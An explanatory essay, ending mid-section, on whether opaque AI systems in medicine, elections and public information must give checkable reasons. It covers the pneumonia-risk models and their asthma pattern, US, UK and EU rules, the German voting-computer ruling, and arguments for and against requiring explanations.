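# Must opaque AI give checkable reasons? Requirements in medicine, elections and public information, and the cost in accuracy

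## Opaque models, reasons and checks

An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. Hospitals use such systems to estimate which patients are in danger, voters ask them how and where to vote, and many people now read news summaries written by AI. Whether an opaque system should have to give reasons is an old question in medical computing and a newer one in law and public life. Requiring reasons could reduce accuracy, because a model simple enough for a doctor to follow may predict less well than an opaque one.

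### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost many times more than home care, and most patients with mild pneumonia preferred to be at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model on old patient records to predict each patient's risk, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital.

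A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of adjustable numerical weights, predicted best. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) report the clearest comparison in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. They used records of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, training the models on 1,601 and testing them on the other 686. The models predicted whether a patient would have a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that adds up weighted risk factors.

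AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, here a patient who did badly, above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who later die, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who survive. Of the six possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranks five correctly and gets only the pair with risks of 0.4 and 0.6 wrong, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every risk would leave it unchanged. In the pneumonia study, the neural network ordered about 86 of every 100 such pairs correctly and logistic regression about 77.

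The team decided against using the neural network on patients, even though it looked like the obvious choice on those figures. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original study, explains why with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The team had also tried a rule learner, a program that turns records into if-then rules. A typical rule, given in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. Caruana and colleagues write that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

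In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, though any doctor would find it absurd to conclude that asthma protected them. They usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of other patients. The records did not show how they would have fared without that care. A model that learned from those records and then helped decide who needed a bed could have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them look safe.

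Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) had anticipated the general problem. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they compared eight methods on 14,199 patients treated in hospital, and stated that their approach assumes a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthmatics are a counterexample. Testing on held-back records would not have exposed the mistake, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care and had mostly survived, so the wrong rule would have improved the score. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) said that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

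The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural network surely had too. Logistic regression had also learned it, but anyone could find the model's weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or to a positive number. The researchers knew ways to repair the neural network for asthma as well, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. Perhaps pregnant women also got more aggressive care, and the network had learned to treat pregnancy as protective against pneumonia. Nobody could list such patterns in the network, so the team went ahead only with models that people could read.

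The loss in accuracy was smaller than the gap between 0.863 and 0.774 suggests. The rule learner scored 0.851 on the same test patients, and the difference from the neural network was not statistically significant. Logistic regression, oddly, did better with 800 training cases (0.829) than with all 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suggest this may be because of how they selected variables. With only 79 dire outcomes in the test set, differences of about 0.01 don't mean much.

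In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger set of 14,199 hospital patients, this time to predict death. They added a newer kind of interpretable model that sums a separate curve for each risk factor.

| Model | Can people read it? | AUC in the 2005 study (dire outcomes, 686 test patients) | AUC in the 2015 reanalysis (deaths, 4,352 test patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | 0.863 | – |
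| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | No | – | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (many small models added together) | No | – | 0.849 |
| Rule learner | Yes | 0.851 | – |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Additive model | Yes | – | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of factors | Yes | – | 0.857 |

The two columns cover different patients and outcomes, so values can only be compared within a column. In the 2015 column, all values are within 0.02 of each other, and the readable additive models perform best. The reanalysis did not rerun a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the new model performs as well on this data as the best networks from the 1990s.

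The additive model had learned the asthma pattern too, and its curves showed two more that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get earlier care and more of it, but they had not confirmed this. The curve for heart rate also looked strange, because the dataset recorded every normal heart rate as zero and the model had no real values between 40 and 120 to learn from. The 1990s worry about unseen patterns was therefore reasonable. But the curves only show the correlations the model has learned, and it still takes someone who knows about asthma to see that the asthma pattern is dangerous.

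### What makes a model opaque

The neural network in the 2005 study was opaque because of its complexity. It averaged the outputs of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, or about 151,000 in all. The researchers could have read every weight without learning how asthma affected the network's predictions.

Secrecy can also make a model opaque, even a very simple one. MediQual, the company that gathered the 14,199 hospital records, did so mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were, and it made the adjustment with a proprietary classification system. Such a system might be short enough to fit on a page, but if the owner keeps it secret, a hospital that gets a bad rating can't work out why. Publishing the system would remove this kind of opacity, but publication would do little to make the neural network understandable. Many commercial chatbots are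 opaque in both ways, because the companies keep the weights secret and outsiders could not interpret them even if they were published.

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. For Ambrosino and colleagues, the ideal model would use a few key findings, and a physician could do the sum on paper. One model in the 1997 comparison came close, with nine variables and ten numerical parameters. But interpretability comes in degrees. The rule sets in that comparison had between 90 and 427 rules each. Any single rule is easy to read, but few doctors could probably keep 427 in mind and say how they interact.

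The accuracy loss of an interpretable model is how much worse it predicts than the best opaque model. In the 2005 figures, that loss is 0.089 for logistic regression and 0.012 for the rule learner, so it depends heavily on which interpretable model is used and how well it is built.

Developers can keep an opaque model and add an after-the-fact explanation of its output, which a separate method produces or the model writes itself. For a chest X-ray it might be a heat map marking the parts of the image that supposedly mattered, and for a chatbot a paragraph of reasoning. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what actually drove the output. If the pneumonia network had given a 40-year-old asthmatic a low risk, mostly because of the asthma, and an explanation tool had listed the patient's age and normal blood pressure, the doctor would have found this sensible and sent the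 patient home. A faithful explanation would have been more useful because it would have named asthma and alarmed the doctor. An explanation can therefore sound right without being faithful, and even a faithful one may describe a model that is badly wrong.

### Understanding a model and checking its output

People don't always need to understand a model to check what it produces. Some outputs are verifiable, meaning that someone can establish that they are correct without understanding the model behind them. In November 2026, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. A day later, after several independent programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines of it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*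 (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran machine checks that finished without errors, but was still drafting an explanation that human readers could follow.

Unlike a proof, a risk score can't be verified case by case, even when the model that produced it is interpretable. If a paper scoring sheet puts a patient's risk of death at 10%, the doctor can follow every step of the sum but can't verify the result, because the patient will either live or die and both are compatible with 10%. Claude's proof is verifiable even though Claude is an opaque model.

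Hospitals can check risk scores by looking at whether about ten in every hundred patients given a 10% risk of death actually die. This check is worth doing, but the asthma rule would have passed it for as long as asthmatics kept going to intensive care, and problems would have started only once doctors acted on the predictions. When a prediction changes the treatment that made it true, old records can't show whether the model is safe, so someone has to either read the model or run a trial.

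Much of what people ask chatbots falls in between. A voter who asks for the address of a polling place can check the answer against the election office's list, and then it hardly matters how the chatbot arrived at it. But the voter has to look, and a person who was going to consult the official list might not have asked a chatbot.

### Grounds for a doctor, a reader and a voter

Grounds are whatever a system offers in support of an output, such as its rule, an explanation, a source or a proof. Which grounds are useful depends on who needs them and what that person can check.

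For a doctor, the reasons are often the factors behind a risk score. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, using the records of 195,901 patients and almost 4,000 features. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, compared with an average of about 9%. The largest factors were the patient's 40 hospital stays, including 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. A doctor can compare these numbers with the patient's file and judge whether they make sense as warning signs, but they don't show why the patient keeps coming back. The next factors, large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug, hint at a persistent infection and heart disease, but the doctor has to infer this.

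A reader who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a news story will more likely get a cited source. The reader can open the page and check whether it backs the statement next to it, a property known as source support. A page may back the statement without faithfully explaining how the chatbot arrived at it, which is probably fine for most readers. A page about something else is a problem because it lacks source support.

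Paper ballots help a voter who wonders whether software counted the votes correctly, because people can recount them by hand whatever the software did. Factors and links are not much help here.

Opaque systems that advise doctors, answer voters or summarise the news therefore raise three questions. Must they give reasons that a person can understand or check? How can anyone test whether those reasons are good? How much accuracy do people lose by choosing a more transparent model?

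## What laws and courts require

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law that makes every opaque AI system give reasons. Legislators and judges have instead set different requirements for different settings. Some rules cover the model as a whole, such as what data it learned from, while others entitle a person to an explanation of a single decision. The strictest standard is probably Germany's for vote counting, under which ordinary citizens must be able to check the result, though nobody has to explain the software.

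### Software that advises American doctors

American law normally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software that advises health professionals from that category. To qualify, the software must work from medical information, such as single test results or clinical guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also offer recommendations to a health professional, and its makers must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

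Software must meet the fourth criterion to escape device regulation, but the criterion doesn't ban opaque models. If doctors can't review a model, the company may still sell it as a device, and the FDA can then ask for evidence that it is safe and works. Roughly, either the doctor or the regulator must be able to check the product. Giving good reasons doesn't make up for failing another criterion, though. A program that reads chest X-rays or gives treatment advice directly to patients remains a device even if it explains every result perfectly.

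The FDA sets out its reading of the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the version of 29 January, which replaced one from 6 January. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell the doctor what the software is for, which patients it suits, and what inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated it:

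- the general approach, which might be a panel of experts, statistical modelling or machine learning
- the data, in enough detail for doctors to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own
- the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies a lot

Most of this would be the same for every patient. For each patient, the FDA recommends that the software show relevant facts and flag problems such as missing or corrupted inputs. It adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software's logic applied to the patient, such as which clinical guideline criteria the patient met.

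None of this requires an interpretable model. The FDA names machine learning among the acceptable approaches, so a neural network could perhaps qualify. But according to Innolitics' transcript, the FDA wants developers to describe the underlying sources in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary.

A developer following the guidance would have told doctors that the pneumonia network had learned from patients treated in hospital. An alert doctor might then have asked whether its predictions would hold for patients at home. But the developer could not have warned them about asthma in particular without already knowing that the network had learned the pattern.

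The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared, and the FDA expects both to happen more often when the decision is urgent.

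In several of the FDA's examples, whether it regulates software depends on how urgent the prediction is, though the model may be equally readable in either case. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA would also leave alone a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for use in planning, but would regulate one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate care.

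It is unclear whether a pneumonia score would be exempt. The FDA's list of potentially exempt software includes programs that offer doctors a choice of tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms. But using a score to decide within minutes whether to send someone home from a crowded emergency department looks more like the time-critical case.

A separate federal rule covers predictive tools supplied with certified electronic health-record software. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users of these tools information called "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness, whether anyone has validated it on people or places it was not built from, and how often it will be updated. The rule applies whether or not the FDA regards the tool as a device. Like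 most of the FDA's list, the source attributes describe the model, and a doctor cannot use them to find out why one patient got a high score. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing them as part of wider cuts to the rules for health-record software. They remain required unless a final rule adopts that proposal.

Both rules suit a tool that does one job and gives one kind of output better than they suit generative AI, which can write an answer to almost any question. The FDA took up generative AI in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which came out on 18 August 2026 as a discussion paper. On its page for the paper, the agency stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change of policy.

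In its discussion paper, the FDA describes an approach that would place each function of a product on a grid, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One axis runs from informing the user to acting without one, and the other measures how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Riskier functions could need more evidence, from benchmark tests before launch to monitoring afterwards. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch if the company monitored the product closely afterwards. These measures all check how well a device performs, and a company could carry them out on a model that nobody understands.

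The paper does address secrecy. Many medical products will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model built by another company. The FDA's idea is that the model's developer could voluntarily file information about it with the agency, and the product's maker could refer to that file with the developer's permission. This would give the regulator more information about the model, but not necessarily the doctor. Covington notes that the maker would still have to evaluate the finished device.

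In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the paper. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments. Covington thinks formal policy may take months or years. The FDA began its work on AI devices more generally with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later.

### British plans for AI in healthcare

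The UK is also putting more weight on monitoring. Its regulator for medicines and devices, the MHRA, set up an independent commission in September 2025. The commission concluded in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that a single check before launch is not enough for products that can change afterwards and perform differently from one hospital to the next.

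Under the main proposals in the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026), new AI models would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation once they had proved safe in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as a product was in service. The public could look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents, and patients would be told when AI played a part in their care.

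*MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists a proposal that the MHRA should make it possible to identify which version of an AI device a hospital is running. An investigator looking into a missed stroke would need to know this, because the version that missed it may no longer be in use.

These proposals would give patients useful facts, but a patient who learns that AI helped read a scan still doesn't know why it flagged a shadow. Doctors might get more. HTN's trade-press summary, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, mentions transparency for the people who use a device. In *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), the MHRA also promises professionals better information and evidence about AI tools. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the commission's technology group, wants developers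 to be honest about uncertainty so that clinicians and patients can judge when to question an output, though a system could report its uncertainty well without giving any reasons.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not create a legal duty by itself, and the device rules do not cover some products. HTN reports that the MHRA does not regulate voice tools as medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise a consultation, or draft letters. An error in a summary can still mislead the next doctor who reads it.

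### Decisions about individuals in the European Union

EU law comes closer to giving people a right to an explanation of a decision about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

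Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated them a bad risk. The customer wanted to know how the agency reached the rating.

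The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency might tell an applicant that the answer would have been yes with one unpaid bill instead of three.

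A company can produce such a statement without understanding its own model, by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. The ruling therefore does not force anyone to use an interpretable model. It does seem to require some faithfulness, because the explanation must describe what the company actually did with the data. A list of changes that would have reversed the decision can be accurate and still leave out much of what the model does, and the person may find it hard to show that something is missing.

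The agency had also invoked trade secrets. The judges did not order it to publish its algorithm, but they did not accept secrecy as an automatic reason to withhold information. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This procedure addresses secrecy but helps less with complexity, since an official can't interpret a neural network's weights any better than the customer can.

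Medical advice usually falls outside Article 22 because a doctor makes the final decision. But in an earlier case, from December 2023, the same court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. A patient might make the same argument about a risk score that hospital staff almost always follow, though neither ruling was about medicine.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses AI more directly, and its relevant duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits,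 guard against automation bias, and disregard or override its recommendations. Both articles are meant to help hospitals and their staff, and neither lets patients demand an explanation.

Patients would have to turn to Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which lets people ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part AI played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the right covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Most AI medical devices are instead classed as high-risk because EU product-safety law already requires an outside body to assess them. Article 86 therefore does not generally cover medical devices, and a patient whose cancer an AI device missed could not rely on it. It does cover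 healthcare uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services.

Much of this has yet to take effect. In 2026 the EU passed an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. For now, people in the EU can use the GDPR rights to an explanation and to human intervention, which the Omnibus left in force.

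### Counting votes

In the German federal election of 2005, about two million people in five states voted on computers from the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only electronically, counted them at the end of the day and displayed the totals, which officials could also print. A federal testing institute had examined sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved the type. The ministry refused to release the test reports to the public because they contained company secrets.

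Two people challenged the election, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) that the use of these machines had been unconstitutional. Drawing on the basic principles of the German constitution, the court required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably and without special expert knowledge. It reasoned that voters hand over power in an election, so they need good reason to trust that parliament reflects their votes. In a republic, the job of checking belongs to the citizens themselves, so the authorities' promise that they have followed the law is not enough.

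The judges thought computers made checking more important because faults in software are hard to see from outside and a single one can affect every machine that runs it. With paper ballots, large-scale fraud takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery. On the Nedap machines, a voter saw only a message that the vote had been registered. The printed totals let officials confirm that the machine had processed as many votes as there were voters, but little else. If 600 people had voted at one machine and a fault had moved 50 votes from one party to another, the total would still have been 600, and a recount on the machine would have read the same altered records.

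The government had argued that testing, seals and secure storage made up for this. The Bundesverfassungsgericht disagreed. It held that even publishing the test reports and source code would contribute little, because only specialists could judge them and the tests took place long before anyone voted. Publishing them could not replace a check that ordinary voters could make on the election itself.

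The court also considered whether accuracy could justify less checking. Supporters said the machines would make the vote more equal by preventing voters from spoiling their ballots by accident and officials from miscounting. The judges didn't need to decide how much this mattered, because a machine that also keeps a separate record for voters to check can prevent the same errors. They gave little weight to speed, noting that Germany usually had provisional results within hours without voting machines. But they accepted that other constitutional aims can sometimes justify weaker public checks, as with postal voting, which allows more people to take part.

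The judgment therefore allows very complicated software. A machine may count votes electronically if it also prints a paper record that the voter can inspect before casting the vote and that officials collect for a later recount. Scanning ordinary paper ballots is also acceptable. This solution does not carry over easily to medicine, because a single patient's risk score cannot be verified the way these election results can.

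The court struck down the regulation that had allowed the machines but upheld the underlying statute, which could accommodate machines with a separate record. It did not order a new election, because it preferred the least drastic remedy, gave weight to keeping an elected parliament in place, and saw no sign that anyone had manipulated the machines. The ruling concerned ordinary software and binds only German authorities.

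Elsewhere in Europe the standards are looser. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's member states on constitutional law, published a code of good electoral practice in 2002. Under the code, electronic voting is acceptable if it is safe and reliable, the system is transparent, and voters can get confirmation of their vote and correct it if necessary. In December 2024 the commission adopted an advisory declaration on how the code applies to digital technology and AI, including their use by the bodies that run elections. Neither text binds other countries to the German test, under which a person without technical knowledge must be able to carry out the check.

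### Chatbots, voters and the news

The rules are weaker for AI that informs voters than for machines that count their votes. Point 8(b) of Annex III to the AI Act lists as high-risk those systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. This would probably include a chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters. It excludes tools that only help campaigns with organisation and logistics, because voters never see their output. A general chatbot that tells people where to vote is not meant to influence the result, so it most likely falls outside the list too, even if it gives someone the wrong address and they miss the vote.

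The European Commission's guidance of March 2024 deals more directly with this problem. It is for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have a legal duty to reduce risks to elections. The Commission recommends that generative AI's answers about elections draw as far as possible on reliable sources, such as information from the electoral authorities. Where possible, the answers should name their sources so that people can check them, and any quotation or reference should represent its source accurately. Companies should also warn users that the AI can make mistakes.

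This is the clearest call for source support in any of these texts, and it applies to the individual answer that a voter reads. But it is guidance, so a platform can choose other measures if it can show that they reduce the risk equally well. A chatbot company has no duty under the guidance if its service falls outside the two categories.

The AI Act's labelling rules, in Article 50, apply more widely but require less. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must put machine-readable marks on images, sound, video and text that their systems generate, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Someone who uses AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest must also say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Omnibus left these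 duties largely in place from August 2026 and gave companies with generators already on the market a few extra months to add the marks.

A label shows how a text was produced, but not whether it is true. An AI-written summary of a court ruling could be correctly labelled, cite no sources and get the verdict wrong without breaching Article 50. The exception for edited text is understandable, since a newspaper that has checked a summary can take responsibility for it. But readers then have to rely on the editor's check, and the law does not require the newspaper to show how careful it was.

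### The requirements side by side

| Rule or proposal | Who receives the information or can check | What it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth criterion of the US decision-support exemption | Doctors and other health professionals | Mostly the model, plus some facts about the patient | In force as a condition for exemption; the FDA's advice on it is not binding |
| US source attributes for health-record tools | Users of the health-record software | The model | Health department proposed removal in December 2025 |
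| UK commission's recommendations | Patients, professionals and the public | Use of AI and the safety of the product | Accepted by the government, not yet legal duties |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The person affected | The individual decision | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations using the system and their staff | The model and how to interpret its output | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
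| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The individual decision | Probably little effect before December 2027; excludes most medical devices |
| German voting-computer judgment | Any citizen | The result | In force in Germany |
| European Commission's election guidance | Users of very large platforms and search engines | The sources of an answer | Not binding |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Readers, viewers and users | Whether AI is involved | Largely in force |

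Legal texts can't show whether these disclosures help the people who receive them. The FDA's exemption rests on the assumption that doctors will rely less on a recommendation if they can review its basis, and the Court of Justice assumes that people can better contest a decision if they learn how different data would have changed it. Both are assumptions about how people behave, and they could be wrong even if every company complied fully.

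## Arguments for and against requiring reasons

People who study medical AI disagree about whether it should have to explain its outputs. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found no consensus and no movement towards one. They describe two camps, which follow the philosophers Alex John London and Luciano Floridi. London puts tested accuracy first, while Floridi would add a demand for explanations to the usual principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy.

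### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

London set out his case in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are right to use treatments that work in careful trials, even if nobody knows why they work.
2. An opaque model that has passed equally careful tests is in the same position.
3. So doctors may use it, and rejecting it for a less accurate model that people can read would harm patients.

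One of his examples is lithium, which psychiatrists have used for decades to stabilise patients' moods without knowing how it works. He also describes plausible theories that caused harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue because they thought this would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false.

London argues that the pneumonia records correctly showed that asthmatics rarely died when they got the usual intensive care, and that the mistake would have been to use a model of those records to decide who needed that care. He would limit each model to tasks on which it has been tested, and compare it with ordinary care in a trial before hospitals adopt it. A trial might well have exposed the asthma problem, but only by sending asthmatics home and seeing some of them get worse, whereas the original team found it by reading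 a rule.

Critics of the drug analogy point out that a model's performance may not carry over to a new hospital. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Another critic they quote notes that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows why she chose it, and can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can also compare the patient with an opaque model's training data if the developer describes it. That seems right for traits such as age or ethnicity, and explaining each result would not have solved the Thai hospital's lighting problem.

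Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think drugs are the wrong comparison for medical AI. They point to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to understand the device well enough to control the ways it can fail. They also argue that a hospital can ask for both trials and explanations rather than choosing between them. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before they test it on anyone.

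Medical machines can also support the case against requiring reasons. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) points out that doctors use MRI scanners they could not fully explain, and remain responsible for how they use them. The scanner and the pneumonia network both make sense as examples if users mainly need to know how a machine fails. Engineers can list most of the ways a scanner goes wrong, but nobody could do that for the pneumonia network. London's claim that doctors can use things they don't understand is therefore well supported in general, but weaker when nobody knows where the failures are.

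### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma defend opaque models more generally, arguing that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives trustworthy results. People can establish this from outside the system by comparing outputs with known answers, checking whether results hold when the model's assumptions change, looking at the model's past successes and failures, and asking experts. So a doctor can be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right without knowing how the system calculated it.

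They add that after-the-fact explanations can't supply this justification by themselves. If a second program draws a decision tree to explain the original model, the doctor needs a reason to think the tree is accurate. She could test the tree, but then she could also have tested the model.

However, a process can be reliable overall but unreliable for a particular patient. Suppose a dosing system is right for 97% of patients but wrong for nearly everyone with a rare kidney disease. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the system even for patients with that disease. Testing by subgroup helps, but only if someone has thought of the subgroup. Among the signs of reliability that Durán and Jongsma list, expert judgement had the best chance of catching the asthma pattern, but the experts needed a readable account of what the system had learned.

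Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief does not determine what to do. If an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are trying to keep the baby safe, and they could not work out who is right by examining how the algorithm works.

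### Explanations that mislead

A requirement to explain could also backfire. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) disputes the idea that an explanation can reassure a doctor about one patient. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. But a doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single result is sound, so she has to fall back on intuition. When a heat map highlights a kidney, for instance, she assumes that the model responded to the kidney, though it may have responded to something irrelevant in the same place. The explanation then makes her more confident without good reason.

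Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. An explanation based on health records can include a patient's weight or blood glucose, and a doctor can judge whether those should matter. This makes the explanation easier to understand, but it may still misrepresent how the model reached its result.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the problem goes deeper than the current tools. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues:

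1. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. So an explanation of a model that people still need must be wrong in some cases.
3. Users can't tell which cases those are, so they can't rely on the explanation or on the model.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it will be wrong for about 100 of every 1,000 patients. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may not show how the model reached its predictions. Rudin imagines a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions from race. A defendant might then hear that the system predicted his rearrest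 because he is black, even though it never used race.

The argument works best against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A credit agency doesn't have to reproduce its whole model to report truthfully that one different input would have changed the answer. Rudin objects separately that partial explanations like this can leave out too much to be useful. She shows two almost identical heat maps for a photograph of a husky, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other the label "transverse flute".

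Rudin therefore agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues about much of what is wrong with explanations, but not about the remedy. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough testing, while Rudin would replace the opaque model. Legislators can't easily avoid this choice because, as *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, an article in *Science*, points out, requiring explanations of opaque medical AI currently means requiring after-the-fact ones. Much depends on how well interpretable models predict. Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful variables such as ages and test results, and London's argument matters most if she is wrong.

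### Consent and individual mistakes

Supporters of requiring reasons often appeal to informed consent. Patients can make an informed choice only if they understand what doctors are offering and can weigh it against what they care about. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, argue that a doctor who doesn't understand an opaque system's advice will struggle to help patients do this.

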